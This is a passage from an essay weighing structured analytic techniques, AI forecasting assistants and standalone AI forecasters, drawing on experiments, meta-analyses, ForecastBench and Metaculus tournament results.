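Bayes' rule has weak points too. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, but one industrial policy could explain both the refinery and the speech. The likelihoods are also judgments. If a bluffing neighbour had a 40% chance of hiring inspectors instead of 20%, the probability of a ban would drop from 53% to 41%. But a colleague can see that this estimate matters and argue about it, which is the benefit supporters of the techniques want.

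### Assumptions, red teams and devil's advocates

In a key assumptions check, analysts list what has to be true for their conclusion to hold and test each item. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper in which analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for and against each, and asked what would follow if that assumption were wrong or no longer true. The ministry's decision rests on the assumption that a stockpile would prevent all €100 million of the loss, which analysts would not test if they worked only on the probability of a ban. If a stockpile would prevent only half the loss, buying makes sense only when a ban is more than 80% likely, and the estimated 53% no longer justifies it.

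A red team thinks as the adversary would, or attacks a plan as an adversary might. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups each make the best case for a rival hypothesis. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. All of these techniques make someone responsible for disagreeing, which helps prevent the silence about doubts that Janis found in the Bay of Pigs meetings.

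### Tests on working analysts

In the most informative test of the analysis of competing hypotheses, 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job, worked on a puzzle with a calculable answer. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the technique before the puzzle and had to use it, while the other half took the course afterwards. Two papers report this one experiment. Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined their written workings.

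The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. If the traits were unrelated to one another, Bayes' rule gave a 46% chance that the man was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

The trained analysts' probabilities missed these figures by an average of 0.26, and the untrained analysts' by 0.21. Random numbers would have missed by 0.33. The gap between the groups could be chance (p = 0.14), but the experiment gives no sign that the technique improved accuracy. Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion. Each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the sums averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group.

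Training did improve some parts of the work. The trained analysts were more likely than the untrained ones to consider all 12 traits (23 of 25, against 17 of 25) and to check how sensitive their conclusion was to changes (15 against 1). They were also much better at telling which traits were informative, but those who did this best were no more accurate than the rest. Only three trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 untrained analysts, probably because the technique has no step for it.

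Only five of the trained analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 weighed consistent evidence too. A defender could object that the group didn't really use the technique, but the 19 had good reason to ignore this part of their training, because the strict rule does badly on this puzzle. If a tribe gets a minus for every observation that has less than an even chance in that tribe, the Conda, Bango and Acanda tie on five, so the rule can't pick out the right tribe. The Dengo, the second most likely tribe, come last with seven.

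Mandel and colleagues then tried two statistical corrections. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to sum to 100% cut the average error by 35% and almost eliminated the gap between the groups. Averaging all 50 adjusted answers as well brought the total reduction to 61%. Part of this came from pulling extreme figures towards the middle, because averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random data. Either correction would cost an agency far less than a training course.

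Supporters of the technique can fairly say that real intelligence problems don't come with a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages. Both papers reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. This reply is convincing for combining evidence, which the puzzle tested directly. It is less convincing for the earlier steps, because the puzzle supplied every hypothesis and relevant fact, so analysts could not benefit from thinking of an explanation that others had missed.

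Older tests gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. They also cite a 2004 experiment in which the technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's existing view, only among people without an intelligence background. Dhami and colleagues note that the 2004 experiment had just 24 participants and that the intelligence professionals showed less bias to begin with. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), neither group favoured evidence of guilt, so the method had no such bias to correct, and the participants taught the method failed to apply it properly.

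Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock criticized the techniques more broadly in 2018. They argued that biases come in opposite pairs, and that a procedure aimed at one, such as overconfidence, can push analysts into the other without anyone measuring it. They also doubted that splitting a judgment into many small ones makes it more reliable, since each small judgment adds its own inconsistency. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with three analysts who agree on everything except when an item deserves two minuses instead of one. Five items count weakly against hypothesis A, and three count more strongly against B. All three analysts give A five minuses, but they give B six, five and three respectively, so the first prefers A, the second sees a tie and the third prefers B.

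### Is accuracy the right test?

Defenders of the techniques reply that prediction is only part of an analyst's job. Artner and colleagues compare an intelligence analyst to a football scout, who helps a coach understand and beat the other team but doesn't try to predict the score. On this view, the techniques succeed if they lead people to consider more possibilities and show their reasoning.

Artner and colleagues looked for these benefits in 63 finished US intelligence papers. Six of the 29 CIA assessments openly used a technique, as did four of the 14 National Intelligence Council papers (two only in a box or an appendix) and eight of the other 20. Papers that used none mostly gave one forecast and assumed that present trends would continue. Those that used a technique covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments somewhat better. However, the reviewers judged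 quality themselves, knowing which papers used a technique, and analysts who already saw several possible outcomes may have been more inclined to write scenarios. The review did not check which forecasts came true.

The evidence on whether the techniques make reasoning visible is less encouraging. Most of the papers with scenarios didn't explain where the scenarios came from. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so a reviewer couldn't have used the matrix to see how they reached it. All 16 untrained analysts whose workings could be compared with their conclusions were consistent.

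The minister also still has to make a decision, however many possibilities the analysts consider. If a paper describes three futures without probabilities, the reader has to guess whether the chance of a ban is above or below 40%, much as Sherman Kent's reader had to guess what "a serious possibility" meant. The techniques look most useful before anyone estimates a probability, when adding a hypothesis or finding a doubtful assumption can still change the question.

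### Assigned and sincere dissent

Devil's advocacy has the most discouraging evidence of the techniques that build disagreement into the process. Artner and colleagues report that, in academic studies, it doesn't necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in their existing view. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than assigned advocates, who tended to make people think of more arguments for the side they were already on. One plausible reason is that people can answer an objection without taking it seriously if they know it is part of a role.

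A language model acting as devil's advocate seems to have the same weakness as a person assigned that role, since everyone knows it was told to argue. But it has no career to protect, so nobody could quiet it with a word in private, as Robert Kennedy did Schlesinger. In a randomised experiment published in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had groups make decisions with the help of an AI recommendation. A language model argued against the recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation led groups to rely on it more appropriately, without adding much to their perceived workload. The target of the objection may therefore matter more than who makes it, so a team that has received a model's draft might do well to have the devil's advocate challenge that draft.

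Before assigning anyone to disagree, though, the ministry could find out who already does. The analyst who put the chance of a ban at 80% because of the export inspectors sincerely disagreed, and the ministry could identify such people from independent first judgments without extra work.

### When models use the techniques

Many of the practitioners Artner and colleagues interviewed said the techniques take too long, especially for work on short deadlines. A language model can draft a matrix in minutes, so it could generate hypotheses and fill in cells for people to check, but in 2024 models weren't ready for this. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4 on three training cases for intelligence analysts, in which the task was to uncover a plot scattered across dozens of reports. The models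 mostly summarised the reports, and their reasoning stayed superficial even with a memory system that tracked lines of investigation.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models in July 2026. Its benchmark contains 988 cases from scientific papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. Fifteen models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, with supporting evidence or a way to test them. Another model compared their answers in pairs, judging among other things how well they fitted the facts and how many distinct directions they covered. These comparisons produced chess-style ratings, with 1,500 as the starting point.

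Each model took the benchmark twice, first answering directly and then with 12 techniques it could choose from. These were adapted from a standard handbook that Heuer co-wrote and included the analysis of competing hypotheses and structured brainstorming. Overall, the techniques made little consistent difference. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained the most (88 points), and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost the most (58 points), but strength didn't predict which models gained.

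The kind of case made more difference. With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models did better in the finance, computing and accident cases, but 12 did worse in the scientific cases. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 100 points on average in the scientific fields and only 15 in the others. Models had to submit a single hypothesis in the scientific cases but could submit any number in the rest, so the techniques may help produce a varied list but get in the way when only one answer is wanted. The subject matter also differed, so the benchmark doesn't establish the cause.

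Zhong and colleagues found that the techniques can backfire, because some models worked through many plausible explanations but dropped most of them from the final answer. A ministry that reads only a model's summary would never see the dropped hypotheses, so it should ask for the full list. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a formal version of this, in which a system passes on competing explanations, and the evidence that would decide between them, until one is strong enough to act on.

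The ratings measure how good a set of hypotheses looks to a judge, and nobody checked whether the best-rated sets contained the true explanation more often. The judge's overall ranking of the models agreed closely with that of human experts, though much less closely in biomedicine. The strongest support for the techniques therefore concerns the quality of the list of explanations, and it comes from the kind of case closest to the ministry's, where the analyst needs a broad list. The benchmark did not test turning the list into a probability, the step at which the British analysts' training had failed to help.

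## The case for giving every analyst an AI assistant

An analyst with a good list of explanations still has to estimate how likely each one is, usually alone and short of time. Supporters of AI assistants would give every analyst a language model to consult at this stage. Within minutes, a model can produce base rates (how often something has happened in similar cases), evidence and counterarguments. The analyst would still make the final judgment, because they know things that no document records and have to answer for the result.

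The clearest reason to give every analyst an AI assistant is that it could help them use base rates. Most of the British analysts in the tribe puzzle ignored the tribes' shares of the population, and a model told to start from base rates would probably have reminded them. For the trade ministry, it could list earlier disputes over minerals and count how many ended in a ban. It could also search the neighbour's speeches and budget papers for any mention of export controls. The analyst who puts the chance of a ban at 80% could ask it for the best argument against that figure before defending the estimate to the head of department.

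An assistant needs no schedule or training course, unlike a Delphi panel or a structured technique. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at less than a cent per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The researchers also note that a conversation adapts to each user. One forecaster may need data, while another needs help turning a hunch into a number.

### Six questions and two assistants

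Schoenegger and colleagues tested the idea on 991 people recruited through a research website in November 2023. Each person forecast six numbers that nobody could know for another five weeks, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100.

Everyone had to consult an assistant at least once. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, instructed to act as a superforecaster. It had to find similar past cases, start from their base rate, adjust for what was different this time, give arguments on both sides and state a range. A second group had the same model with the opposite instructions: ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and pose as a forecaster with an excellent record. Neither assistant had internet access. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker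 model, which was told not to give forecasts.

The researchers measured how far each answer fell from the truth and capped the most extreme errors. They divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question so that they could average across questions. The control group's average error was 0.89. People with the careful assistant averaged 0.68 (24% lower), and people with the overconfident one averaged 0.64 (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

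The first two columns of figures in the table show how far off each assistant was when the researchers gave it only the question. The other three show the people's average errors.

| | Careful assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone | People in the control group | People with the careful assistant | People with the overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
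| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average without the hash rate | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

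### Why a bad adviser helped

The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions, and its forecast for migrants was almost six times the true number. Yet its users beat the control group on five questions and the users of the careful assistant on three.

Part of the puzzle comes from a single question about bitcoin's hash rate, the computing power behind its network. The hash rate is an enormous number that few people would know, and some participants apparently confused it with bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer among users of the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and closer to the truth only because it was higher. Without this question, the careful assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a gap unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). But Schoenegger and colleagues ran this comparison after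 seeing the data, so confirming it would require repeating the experiment.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that even a deliberately bad adviser produced a 29% gain because talking through numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many participants had no idea how large the answers should be. Someone who has never thought about the world's daily flights might guess 5,000 or 5 million, and any assistant that offers a figure of roughly the right size prevents such errors. The raw answers support this explanation. The groups' averages on some questions differed by a factor of up to a thousand, so the researchers changed their planned method of capping errors. They also found that most of the overconfident assistant's advantage came from having fewer answers at the cap.

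The question about flights shows how forgiving the scoring was. The overconfident assistant's forecast was 46% too high, but its users' average error was only 0.03. If most of them copied the assistant, one unit of error equaled about fifteen times the true number of flights, so a 46% miss would barely affect the score.

On this reading, the experiment mostly shows anchoring helping people, because a poor anchor is better than none for someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude. The ministry's analysts, by contrast, know their subject, and their answer has to lie between 0 and 100%. They should expect a smaller gain than 24 to 28%, and an assistant that confidently answers 90% could do real harm to a team that would otherwise have said 30%.

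The experiment also had no group without an assistant, because the researchers wanted all three groups to engage with the task equally. They concede that their data can't rule out that assistants make people do worse than they would alone, though they think this is unlikely.

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked 223 people at the University of Auckland to predict 24 results of an experiment on how people judge men and women who show anger at work. Everyone first answered unaided, then revised their answers with either a GPT-4 chatbot or an internet search. The median participant's squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with the search. Only the chatbot group's improvement was statistically significant, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly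 from each other. GPT-4 therefore helped a little, and perhaps no more than a search engine.

Studies of consultants, call-centre staff and writers had suggested that AI helps the least skilled most. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same pattern, but stronger and weaker forecasters gained equally. However, they judged skill from three quick questions, which is too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

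### What happened to the group's answer

Schoenegger and colleagues expected a shared assistant to harm the group's answer for the same reason that a shared draft can. To test this, they compared the three groups' medians on each question.

Across all six questions, the error of the median was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the careful assistant and 0.41 with the overconfident one. Without the hash rate question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. The researchers concluded that the assistants did not consistently harm the crowd's accuracy, and took no position beyond that.

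Without the hash rate question, individuals with the overconfident assistant made errors 29% smaller than the control group's, but the error of their median was almost twice that of the control group's median. One likely reason is that a median already discards wild guesses, so the crowd needed little help with orders of magnitude, while the assistant's forecasts were too high every time and gave its users a shared bias. The median of the careful assistant's users was still more accurate than the control group's (an error of 0.11 against 0.15), though their advantage was smaller than it was as individuals. Correlated errors would produce this pattern, but the result depends on dropping a question after the fact. The test also compared only the accuracy of the medians, not how varied the answers were or how far people's errors were correlated.

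In *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that groups of people who received AI advice did far worse than groups without it, in simulations based on their experimental data. They proposed giving each person different, personalised advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups. In the Auckland data, by contrast, the squared error of the group's average forecast fell from 0.13 to 0.08 after people consulted GPT-4. GPT-4 was better than the people it advised, which can make up for a good deal of lost variety.

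### Executives and Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports the best-known result against assistants. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either discussed their forecasts with peers or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

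Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT relies on historical trends, and Nvidia's shares had risen steeply for years. People may defer to an answer that sounds authoritative, and a model is not restrained by a fear of losing money. Executives in a group, by contrast, may temper one another's enthusiasm.

The accuracy result is much weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because all 300 people were forecasting the same event. Suppose the share stood at $100, the ChatGPT group's average forecast was $115, and the peer group's was $103. If the price ended the month at $98, the peer group would look more accurate, but if it ended at $120, the same experiment would show that ChatGPT improves executives' forecasts. Repeating the exercise with 50 shares over different months would make the result more reliable, but recruiting 3,000 executives to forecast the same share would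 not.

The changes in optimism and confidence are better evidence, because the researchers could observe them in every participant whatever the price did. Professional traders struggle to predict a share price a month ahead, so a chatbot could have told the executives little that would justify more confidence. The extra confidence would have been a mistake even if the price had soared. It is less certain that talking to colleagues reliably reduces overconfidence, because discussion can also make people more optimistic. The groups Janis studied talked themselves into a sense of invulnerability.

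The executives probably gained less from their assistants than the online forecasters did. An executive can look up today's price, which is an excellent first estimate of next month's, so ChatGPT could add little except a story about the trend. The online forecasters often lacked a sensible starting point, and almost any figure improved on their own. The ministry's analysts seem more like the executives. An assistant is likely to help them most by supplying facts they don't yet have, such as a count of past disputes, and least by giving a second opinion on the overall probability.

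### Augmentation and synergy

An AI assistant can help in two senses. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the pair does better than either does alone. The Auckland study found augmentation without synergy. The median person's squared error was 0.27 unaided and 0.23 with GPT-4, but the median answer from GPT-4 alone had an error of 0.09, so using the model without the people would have been far more accurate.

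Researchers compare such results across studies with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation s. Leaving out a small correction for sample size:

$$g_{\text{augmentation}} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pair}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s} \qquad g_{\text{synergy}} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pair}} - \max(\bar{x}_{\text{human}}, \bar{x}_{\text{AI}})}{s}$$

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23).

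In October 2026 the same team published an update covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the system repeats the process as new studies appear. The update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. Synergy was −0.35, based on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new synergy figures overlap, so there is no good evidence that synergy has worsened, but it is still negative despite better models.

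The augmentation estimate of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Only about one experiment in eight tested the AI alone, so the synergy estimate comes from a small and possibly unusual subset. Removing eight outlying experiments moved that estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, still clearly negative. The automation seems a smaller concern, because a model from a different company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

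### Why the pair loses to the machine

A person who can see a model's answer can still do worse than the model. Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, a model does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 48, both are wrong on 8, and they disagree on 44. The model is right on 32 of those 44, or 73%. An analyst who always deferred to the model would score 80%. One who picked the right side in 60% of disagreements would score 74% (48 + 0.6 × 44), which is 14 points better than working alone but 6 points worse than the model. To achieve synergy, the analyst would have to pick the right side in more than 73% of disagreements.

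If the figures are reversed and the analyst is the stronger of the two, the analyst gets 80% by always sticking to their own answer. Deferring to the AI in a few well-chosen cases then produces synergy. People tend to give advice too little weight, which does them little harm when they are better than the adviser and a lot when they are worse.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, synergy was +0.46 when the human alone beat the AI and −0.54 when the AI alone beat the human. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73%. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with an AI that also scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Berger (2026), in *Beyond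 AI advice*, likewise attributes the poor results of AI advice to people not distinguishing correct from incorrect advice well enough.

By 2026, AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. Most analysts are not among the best, so when they work with an AI on questions with checkable answers, the analyst is more likely to be the weaker partner.

The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. Synergy was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creating open-ended content, such as text or images. The estimate for creation rests on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two was significant. In the ministry's work, writing a list of hypotheses is closer to creation, while choosing whether to buy the stockpile is a decision, so an assistant may help more early in the process than at the end.

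In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better on both measures when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. That supports the original idea of a partnership, where the model counts past disputes and the analyst judges whether this neighbour is different. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors separately without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. Averages also hide large differences between people. In a small Berkeley pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), results varied sharply with how forecasters used the model.

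Negative synergy is a decisive objection only if the ministry could let the model decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the right measure when full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or when people can catch rare but very costly errors. A minister who has to explain a €40 million purchase to parliament will probably want a named official behind the advice. The fair comparison is then with the same official working unaided, and officials usually do better with the assistant.

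### Can people learn when to trust the model?

Defenders of AI assistance also argue that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told which answers were right. They therefore could not find out whether the AI deserved more trust than they were giving it.

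Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback, telling them the correct answer as they went along. Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was larger, with synergy at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps people only if they can check it against results. Otherwise, it may just make the advice more persuasive. This could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no difference on average.

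The positive figure rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Only four of the ten feedback studies had conditions with explanations. Their participants predicted whether offenders would reoffend, judged product reviews, answered law-school admission questions, and classified images of things such as leaves and livers. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else may explain the better results in the feedback studies. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also note that averaging over a whole session hides any improvement during it, so the true benefit of learning could be larger than their estimate.

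In three studies that published results case by case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when the task gave them informative signals. People learn little from late or noisy feedback, and the ministry will wait a year to find out whether the neighbour has banned exports. Even then it will have only one outcome to learn from. To learn when to trust their assistant, its analysts will have to practise with it on questions that resolve sooner, such as next month's customs figures.

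## The case for letting AI make the forecast alone

Some people would let AI make the forecast alone, rather than have analysts practise for months with an assistant to learn when to trust it. Officials would write the question, an AI forecaster (usually a language model with search and several passes) would supply the probability, and officials would decide what to do about it. On this view, a person who adjusts the AI's number now adds cost and, on average, error, which fits the negative synergy that Vaccaro and colleagues measured. The trade ministry would still define what counts as an export ban and work out that the stockpile is worthwhile if the probability of a ban is above 40%, but it would get its forecast from the AI instead of ten analysts.

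Since averaging helps whenever errors differ, the argument needs more than a machine that is as good as a person. Suppose the forecaster's error variance is 1, the analyst's is v, and their errors have correlation r. The simple average of the two has variance

$$\frac{1 + v + 2r\sqrt{v}}{4}$$

which is below 1 only if v + 2r√v is below 3. With unrelated errors, the analyst improves the average as long as their error variance is less than three times the machine's. With r = 0.5 the limit falls to 1.7 times, and with r = 0.8 to 1.2 times. An analyst who has read the machine's forecast and the same news probably has a high r, and so must be nearly as good as the machine to be worth including. Most of the evidence on how good the machines are compares them with superforecasters, people whose tournament records put them among the most accurate forecasters. Few ministries employ any.

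### How an AI forecaster works

The leading systems run ordinary language models inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes them through a long research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the scaffold built by the company Cassi AI. This scaffold generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent documents, and filters them for relevance and date. Several models then each make a forecast, and another language model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

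For the ministry, the sub-questions might include how many earlier mineral disputes ended in a ban, whether the neighbour has drafted a law, and how much its budget depends on the exports. If five forecasts came back at 25, 30, 35, 40 and 60%, a fixed rule would take the median, 35%. A model that reads the reasoning might drop the 60% forecast because it counted a new licensing form as a ban, which would lower the median to 32.5%.

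A builder can add a calibration step, which corrects a bias that shows up on questions with known answers. If a system's forecasts have always sat too close to 50%, the builder can stretch each probability p with

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

and choose the a that would have scored best on past questions. With a = 1.5, the 32.5% becomes 25%. The correction helps only if new questions resemble the old ones, and the ministry's might not.

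Simple versions also work fairly well. Metaculus runs its own bots with news summaries and one short prompt, which includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model must write down the time left before the question resolves, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no", one that leads to "yes", and then a probability. One of these bots won Metaculus's bot tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these bots finished in the top ten.

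Bots with better scaffolds overtook them. The winner that spring, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, and combined several runs. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* surveyed the tournament's bot makers and found that using a top model for the final forecast correlated only 0.20 with performance. It advised builders to work on research features before reasoning features. The survey's correlations come from 48 bots, so they may partly be noise.

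AI's speed is easier to establish. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a FutureSearch system how likely it was that a new philanthropic project would help halve the US rate of colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The system cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the question was read. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right, and nobody will know until 2040.

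de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why speed might also improve accuracy. He is a skilled human forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and who now works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen. People often fall back on judgment, he argues, because the full analysis would take too long. A machine can base nearly every part of a forecast on past cases. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He also lists faults: the systems can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes overconfident.

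### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the main public comparison between AI forecasters and superforecasters. Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced it in *ForecastBench* (2025). The benchmark keeps adding new questions so that no model can have learned the answers in training. Half the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms and tend to concern one-off events.

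Since March 2026 the institute has published scores on an index equal to (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the Brier score. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported in October that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI forecaster 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. The superforecasters' score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and the ordinary people's average to about 0.138.

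AI caught up with superforecasters sooner than most people expected. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In February 2026, the median superforecaster on an expert panel thought AI would pass ForecastBench's human baseline by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026, several systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, and Cassi AI's ranked above it on market questions.

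The evidence of a gap was not equally weak for every system called "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters. If Cassi AI's system were exactly as accurate as they were, luck alone would produce a shortfall at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-value was about 0.15, so a somewhat worse forecaster could easily have passed the same test. The institute says its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

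It also concedes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The AI models answered later questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable every month. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but according to Harford it was still gathering human forecasts in mid-October, so the parity claim still rested on the old ones.

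One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set one model against the median forecast of a crowd. That objection is weaker now that the leading entries combine several models.

### Metaculus's matches against professionals

Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the bots both answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on 198 other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. It combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

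On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a 49% probability when the professionals gave it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
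| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. This gives the interval in the last row. A gap of −0.26 corresponds to 59.8% against 60%, but the interval is wide enough that either side could be ahead by several points. The improvement since spring could easily be due to chance, unlike the leap between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

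The best individual professionals still outperform the best individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. In spring, nine of the ten had beaten every bot. Individual rankings depend more on luck than team results do, and the four people who finished first among hundreds of entrants won't necessarily do so next season. Still, a ministry that used only the winning bot could not expect to match a team of bots. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

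Adding more bots made the forecasts worse. All 274 summer entrants together scored −12.08, and in spring scores began to fall once the team had more than ten bots. Taking the median doesn't help when weak bots outnumber strong ones.

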